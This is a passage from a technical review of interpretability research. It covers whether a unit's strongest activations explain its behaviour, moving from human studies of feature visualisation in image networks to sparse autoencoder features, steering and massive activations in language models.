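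In *Exemplary natural images explain CNN activations better than state-of-the-art feature visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a feature map very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the map's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues.

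The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%, the rate for guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, with 72% accuracy for optimised images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

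People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Accuracy was only slightly higher for feature maps picked for their clear pictures than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a modest effect, but they give little support to the suspicion that published pictures work only because researchers select the best ones.

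Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that optimised images contain less information about a unit. They may just be harder to read, and a few participants called them exhausting to understand.

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy, to estimate the most that people could learn from the images. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses, so a participant might succeed by noticing a general resemblance to one set of references, without knowing which part of the picture affected the response.

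### Covering part of a photograph

According to Olah and colleagues, the strength of optimised images is that they show which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

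Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers. Workers who saw nine optimised images were right about 67% of the time. Accuracy was 66% to 67% for those who instead saw nine photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Workers who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time.

That last figure is above 50% because general knowledge helps. A participant could have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

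*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure that separates what people learn from an explanation from what they could have guessed:

explanation utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

Optimised images have a utility of about 7 percentage points in the occlusion task, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment with pairs of photographs. The difference makes sense if people mostly learn what kind of picture activates a unit, and much less about which part of the picture activates it. Resemblance doesn't help in the occlusion task because both copies show the same photograph.

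The task itself caused part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size may cover only some of what activates a unit, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. But these problems affected every condition equally, so they don't explain why optimised images did no better than photographs.

Improved optimised images may help people make more accurate predictions. Fel (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, describes the same task with 174 participants and a newer method called MACO, which keeps the strength of each wave pattern in the image fixed during the search. People who saw MACO images were significantly more likely to choose correctly than people who saw images made with the older method. This result doesn't show that MACO images work better than photographs. *VITAL* (2025) also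 used occlusion questions to compare visualisation methods, so the task seems to be becoming a standard test.

### Less extreme images and larger models

The original studies of both tasks used only GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, and photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task that uses pairs of photographs to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights and biases, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

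Accuracy with photographs as references was around 80% for all nine networks, and the differences between them were mostly not significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Larger networks could have been expected to do better because they have more units, so they might not need to store several features in one, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for every network.

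For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also tested people on less extreme images. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at lower percentiles. With optimised images as references, accuracy was close to chance even at the 99th percentile.

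Some decline is inevitable, because the two test photographs become closer in activation. But a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. It is "less extreme" only compared with the nine references, which come from the very top of more than a million images. In ResNet-50, one of the two networks tested, Oikarinen and Weng found that almost half of a channel's effect comes from images between the top tenth and the middle of the ranking. People's predictions were already getting worse before the test reached that range.

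Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions were unfair. If a unit's strongest activations formed a separate cluster, the references would illustrate one kind of behaviour and the test photographs another. But they found that activations formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly. This doesn't fully rule out a difference in behaviour, because different things can produce different parts of one hump, as with the ResNet-50 unit that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. If many units behave this way, the test was fair and the references were unrepresentative of the units' behaviour.

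A unit that people predicted well in the easy version wasn't necessarily predictable in the harder ones. So a clear set of top images doesn't reliably indicate that people will understand the unit's more ordinary responses.

### How much comes from the strong responses?

Even the scores of around 80% overstate how much people learn from a unit's strongest responses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the easy task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about what activates it. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a more recent kind of network without convolutions).

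Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the test photographs. If those references all show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer. This shortcut can change which network looks easier to understand. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting each network's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

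The shortcut doesn't undermine the finding that photographs help more than optimised images. In the earlier experiment, photographs also helped more when participants saw only one strongly activating image and so had nothing to rule out.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. They also tested features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, where each entry ideally has one meaning. Participants saw an optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six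 vision transformers.

A network trained only to label ImageNet photographs scored 86 for how well people's clicks located its features, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80, and people's descriptions of these models' features also fitted the images less well. Accuracy at classifying images didn't predict the scores. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to locate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the models. However, six models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and in the 2023 data a clearly localised peak did not reliably show that people could predict a unit.

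### What a maximum reveals about a function

Clearer pictures or more practice might improve people's predictions, but only up to a limit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that knowing where a function peaks need not reveal much about its other values, however good the pictures are.

They treat a unit as a function f from images to activations, with every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They also assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Suppose the image is a single pixel and there are two units, G and H.

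| Brightness of the pixel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of G | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 10 |
| Activation of H | 0 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |

Both units respond most to white, with an activation of 10, and least to black, with an activation of 0. Their visualisations are identical. But at mid-grey, G's activation is close to 0 and H's is close to 10. Anyone predicting from the visualisation has to make the same prediction for both units, so the error for one of them will be at least 4.8. Someone who always predicted 5 without looking at the visualisations would never be wrong by more than 5.

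The theorem says that this can happen to any unit. For every rule that turns a visualisation into predictions, and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualisation for which

largest error over all inputs ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

The right-hand side is the largest possible error from always guessing the halfway point. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and still holds if we know that the activation never falls as pixels get brighter, or that the function consists of straight pieces, as G and H do. A second theorem shows that the visualisation can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

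The extremes help predict the rest of a unit's behaviour only under strong assumptions about its function. If G's activation had to be a straight-line function of one pixel's brightness, the two extremes would determine it completely. With two pixels, they may not determine even a weighted sum. For example, one unit could have weights 0.9 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, and another could have weights 0.1 and −0.9 and a bias of 0.9. Both have their highest activation, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. When both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

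This last ambiguity arises because each pixel has a fixed range. Erhan and colleagues instead fixed the input's norm, which makes the input that activates the unit most proportional to the weights, so the two pictures would differ. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable penalty in the search could make such simple units predictable. But units deep in a network aren't weighted sums of pixels.

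The theorem proves that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks do. People's success with extreme photographs doesn't contradict the theorem, since their way of reading the pictures may happen to suit the units they saw. But they can't tell from the pictures alone when it doesn't. The same argument applies to photographs, because two units can share their nine strongest images and still differ on the rest.

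Tentative evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to predict. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction during its first steps. People did better on units where it turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores. However, the distance of the whole path from a straight line showed no relationship with their scores.

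### Different paths through the network

An optimised image might activate a unit for different reasons than a photograph does. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the two kinds of image produce in every layer of GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. If an optimised image of a cat shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

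The similarity score is a rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two from different classes. Optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

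Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do this by repeating the comparison with two sets of photographs that differ from the training data, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In most layers, photographs of the same class from these sets were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ordinary photographs.

They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong for the method as a whole. The test used one network, one optimisation method and ten classes, and it didn't cover pictures of hidden units, which people could use to predict responses to photographs. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so scattered fragments of a cat might score low even if they contain the right features. Still, differences in the middle layers are a concern, because those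 layers are supposed to detect parts of objects that both kinds of image should share. Strongly activating photographs avoid the problem, since the network processes them like any other photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

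None of these studies measured how much a unit affects the network's output. Choosing between two photographs tests whether a unit's strongest responses are representative of its other responses, and the occlusion task tests whether people can tell which part of the input affects the unit's activation. In both tasks, the correct answer depends only on the unit's activation, so the scores would be the same even if the unit had no effect on the output.

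Colin and colleagues came closest to connecting how well people understand a feature with how much it matters to the network's output. For each of 559 photographs, they used gradient × activation to estimate which three features contributed most to the network's prediction, and tested people on those. They used activation strength only to choose the images that illustrated each feature. Because they tested only features with a large contribution, the results can't show whether features that people understand easily matter more than others.

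Defenders of feature visualisation usually argue that it suggests hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend it for exploration and advise against using it for confirmation. Even if the hypotheses are often wrong, the method can be useful as long as they are tested. In the image-captioning example, optimised pictures of branches without birds led Nguyen and colleagues to test the network on a photograph with the bird edited out.

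If a hidden unit appears to detect dog faces, researchers can test this by looking at images from its whole range of activations and by covering the faces in some photographs. Neither check shows whether the network needs the unit, so they would also have to ablate it and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed an automated score that replaces people's judgements with a measure of how similar images look. The score correlates well with the human results, so researchers could use it to find the units whose pictures they should trust least. But like the human task,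 it does not measure how much a unit affects the network's output.

This defence is sound but limited, because photographs are easier to obtain than optimised images and did at least as well in both tasks. Combining the two didn't help in the occlusion task either. The best argument for optimised images is therefore that people can occasionally use them to form a hypothesis they wouldn't get from any photograph, such as a branch without a bird.

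The defence also relies on people noticing when they need to check. Colin and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with one another for that model.

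## Does activation strength indicate importance in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one. At each token it has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which contains units much like those in an image classifier. A unit has one activation per token, so its top-activating examples are passages of text containing a token that activates it strongly.

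These examples can be as mixed as the images for a vision unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* shows a neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium that activates strongly on commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

Reading passages by hand is slow, so researchers now use other language models to do it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call the usual procedure MaxAct and trace it to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons. Researchers run a large dataset through the model, collect the passages with the highest activations (sometimes with a few from lower in the range), and have a second model describe what the passages have in common.

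### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Much of this work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained an autoencoder to rewrite the 512 activations, x, as a sum over 4,096 features:

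x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a unit vector of 512 numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, so most features have zero activation on any given token.

Because every direction has the same length, a feature with an activation of 6 adds a vector twice as long as a feature with an activation of 3. Features therefore can't be rescaled freely, which is what makes neurons hard to compare. But the rest of the model may not use what the stronger feature adds. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder learns only from activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that are irrelevant to how the network functions.

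A TopK autoencoder instead computes all the feature activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, activations of 9, 4, 3 and 0.5 would become 9, 4, 0 and 0. Delisle and Tan (2026) kept at most 64 out of 3,072 for GPT-2 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

This builds into the autoencoder the assumption that stronger activations matter more. That's reasonable for reconstruction, since dropping the smallest terms of a sum usually reduces accuracy the least, and training can adapt the features to the cut-off. But the feature with an activation of 3 might have determined the next word, and after the cut it will look inactive on that token to anyone studying the autoencoder.

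### Weak and strong activations of one feature

Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activate the feature, 81% are Arabic. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. A feature for DNA sequences behaves similarly. All ten randomly chosen examples with activations above 6 were DNA. The lower range contained many tokens that a simple test didn't recognise as DNA, though some of them were real DNA sequences.

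The strongest examples therefore make the feature look more specific than its full range of activations would. Bricken and colleagues argue that this matters little because large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. When they set the Arabic feature to zero, they found that it had helped predict Arabic text both at high activations and at about half that level, but had larger effects at the higher level. They also found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic script.

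Bricken and colleagues' reasoning is sound for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the score of each possible next token is close to proportional to its activation. For larger models, they concede that the claim rests on heuristic arguments and "doesn't have a watertight argument". In a model with nonlinear layers, changing only the strength of activations can produce a qualitatively different output. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that scaling up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar made an image classifier label it a cheetah. Bricken and colleagues also chose the Arabic and DNA features because they were easy to analyse, so other features may show a less clear pattern.

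In a much larger study, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and tested descriptions across the whole range of activation strengths. For each feature they sampled, a language model wrote a description from strongly activating examples. Another model then used the description to order three passages by activation, one low, one medium and one high. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six.

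They also measured each feature's "dominance", its share of the total feature activation on an input, averaged over inputs. The quarter of features with the highest dominance had descriptions that gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it appeared in 65.2% of the individual autoencoders. It was larger for TopK autoencoders, at 5.1 percentage points, and not significant for two of the seven designs. The dominant features also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates (features with almost the same direction) as the average active feature.

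Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as "those contributing most to model computation", but dominance measures only how much of the autoencoder's activation a feature accounts for. They acknowledge elsewhere that a feature's causal role also depends on how later layers use it. Their result shows that strong features are somewhat harder to describe, but not whether those features affect the output more.

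### What activates a feature and what it does

In language models, the difference between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output is easy to see, because both are text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the top-activating passages would probably call it a business feature.

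They tested two ways of describing a feature by its output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token, and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value on a sample of texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. As in MaxAct, a language model then writes the description, here using either list.

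To test how well a description captured what activates the feature, another model wrote five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. To test how well the description captured the feature's effect, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts best matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

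MaxAct usually did best on the first test and worst on the second. In the second test, for autoencoder features in the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the judge picked the right texts 49.2% of the time using MaxAct's descriptions, compared with 56.5% using VocabProj's and 54.9% using TokenChange's. Combining the methods gave better descriptions on both tests. Since 49.2% is well above chance, the top-activating passages contain information about a feature's effect, but they leave out some of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the output test is fairly noisy.

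They also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23%, the VocabProj description was a broader version of the MaxAct one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the two. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

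Top-activating examples also depend on the dataset. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their dataset activates it, and up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma-2's autoencoders were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions to write new prompts for a sample of dead features. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the hidden states and 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the features that activated needed only a start-of-text marker and a single token.

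### Choosing features for steering

Steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards some concept, is a practical test of what a feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. They found these tokens in the same way as in VocabProj.

The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they run the prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplify the feature. If r is the rank of the most favoured of the 20 tokens among the model's predictions, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

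P = (1 − r/V) · p

with and without the amplification, and subtract. A token that rises from almost no chance to first place with a probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B is strongly active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it heavily made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes the word "hair", and with the right amplification the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

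Of 6,800 features randomly sampled from two sizes of Gemma-2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. This makes sense because a feature that predicts "hair" has to be active before the word appears, so it is usually active on some other word. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores in the last third, while both were low in the middle layers.

Arad and colleagues then kept only features with high output scores. With the strictest filter, the average number of promoted tokens in the generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But their measure counts the same 20 tokens as the output score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. AxBench, a separate benchmark, is a fairer test because it rates whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows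 instructions.

| Steering method, Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, relative to the scores that AxBench first reported. Relative to their own rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. That is still a clear improvement, even though the filter selects features without considering what activates them.

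These results concern the content of the top-activating text more than the strength of activations. A feature with an input score of 0 is active on words other than those it promotes, and those activations can still be strong. Steering also forces a feature to values it may never reach on ordinary text, so the output score measures the effect a feature can have rather than its usual effect.

Work from 2026 uses activation statistics to shortlist features. *Look Before You Steer (2026)* ranks features by how much more often they are active on a task than on neutral text and keeps the top 300. It then amplifies or suppresses each one, sums the absolute changes in probability across all possible next tokens, and discards the feature if the total is below 0.01. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* reports that, across several steering methods and tasks,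 choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour doesn't give the most effective set.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in the models' hidden states are vastly larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations qualified. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

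These activations always appear at the same few positions in the hidden state, and only on certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens are the first token of the text, whatever it is, and the first full stop or line break. In other models, the tokens also include words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The activations' values hardly vary. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6.

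Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model as normal. The table shows perplexity (lower means better text prediction) on a set of Wikipedia articles and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
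|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. By that test, the strongest activations in the model are also by far the most important. But replacing them with constants changes almost nothing, so the model needs them to be present without needing them to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to the biases in an ordinary layer. These activations are very nearly a real case of the earlier hypothetical unit that outputs 50 for every image.

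Feature visualisation would not help explain such a position in the hidden state, because its top-activating examples in LLaMA2-13B would be the opening tokens of arbitrary texts, and these tokens have nothing else in common.

The model appears to use massive activations to control attention. Each token divides a fixed amount of attention among itself and the tokens before it. In the layers after massive activations appear, most of that attention goes to the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with explicit biases added to the attention step, it did not develop massive activations.

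*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models (2026)* traces the massive activations to one fixed position in the input to a particular feed-forward layer, and they appear once the value there passes a threshold. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink (2026)*, the normalisation step that follows turns the affected hidden states into nearly constant vectors with few large entries, which makes attention sinks possible. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All (2026)* found that removing the sinks completely made models worse but weakening them moderately made models better, so testing only complete removal would have missed the improvement.

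### How massive activations distort autoencoders

Massive activations also affect the tools researchers use to find important features. Delisle and Tan measured this in ten language models, starting with the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which hidden states vary most. In the middle layers, massive activations cause PC1 to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

The usual score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is its squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. Delisle and Tan calculate the same fraction after removing PC1, and call the result the content error. If w is PC1's share of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

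total error ≈ (1 − w) × content error

If the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an autoencoder could miss 30% of the remaining variance and still have a total error of only 0.3%. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

They measure a feature's importance by ablation, running the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction with that feature set to zero and recording how much the prediction loss rises. They also train each autoencoder several times from different random starting points. A feature counts as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

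In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, different runs shared only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. If important features reflect something real in the model, different runs should find them more reliably than other features.

This happens because different combinations of features can reproduce PC1. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the autoencoder has to produce (6, 0). A single feature in that direction can do it with an activation of 6. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, each with an activation of 5, because their second components cancel. Setting the first of these to zero leaves (3, −4), which removes half of the PC1 component and adds a large error in the second component. Either feature therefore looks very important, but another run could use a different pair.

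Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. They make up about 1% of the features in use but account for 2 to 66 times that share of total importance. In four models, removing only the part of a top-50 feature that lies outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, which supports the cancellation explanation.

TopK selection allows this because it limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. In the example, the single feature needs a total activation of 6 and the pair needs 10, so a penalty on activation size favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

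A more general remedy is to remove PC1 before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the shared fraction from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well. It also gave better features for steering. When Delisle and Tan used five top-ranked features to switch the verb in a sentence between "is" and "are", success rose from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, though only to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

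The problem isn't universal. Two Gemma-2 models, in which PC1 is less dominant, shared 87% and 92% of their top features before any correction. The choice of zero as the replacement value also matters. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's nonzero activations in GPT-2 with other values from its normal active range, 83% of the most important features were shared without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5%, so a better replacement value doesn't always solve the problem. Even ablation, the standard for judging activation strength, can therefore pick out features whose importance depends on how one autoencoder happened to divide up a signal.

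### Activation size as a shortcut

Some researchers still read importance directly from activation size. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) rank the tokens in a sentence by the length of their hidden states in layer 8 of BERT, an older language model. The method needs one pass through the model and no gradients. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the top three tokens are "prime" (21.98), "minister" (21.41) and "Canada" (21.40). Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer prioritises meaningful words.

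The evidence is weak. The word "of" scores 21.38 in the same sentence, almost as high as "Canada", and in "Who is the president of France?" the question mark has the second-highest score. Ghosh and colleagues don't test whether removing tokens or activations changes the output. They cite massive activations to support linking size with importance, but in the models that Sun and colleagues studied, ranking tokens by those activations would put the first token and punctuation at the top.

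The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously calls ranking units by activation size a "lightweight heuristic" and recommends it as a first pass to narrow down candidates for stricter tests. A large activation shows that something is strongly present, but "does not guarantee causal necessity", because a later layer might cancel it. The ranking also depends on the data, since units for a behaviour stay inactive if no text in the dataset elicits it. To establish causes, Zhang and colleagues prefer to ablate a unit or replace its activation with the value from a different input, but both methods are slow to run on every unit.

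A middle course is to include the outgoing weights. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, look for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. If ā is a neuron's average activation over a set of inputs and w is the list of its outgoing weights, its score is

score = ‖ā · w‖

which is the size of the average activation times the length of w. They take the highest-scoring neurons on harmful requests and discard those that also score highly on harmless ones.

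Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this score, and it ranks units A, B and C from the first worked example in the same order as ablation. But it measures only how much a neuron adds to the hidden state, whereas gradient × activation also estimates what later layers do with it. The score also averages activations before taking the size, so positive and negative values can cancel. The neurons that Shi and colleagues score can have negative activations, and one that is at 5 on half the inputs and −5 on the other half gets a score of zero.
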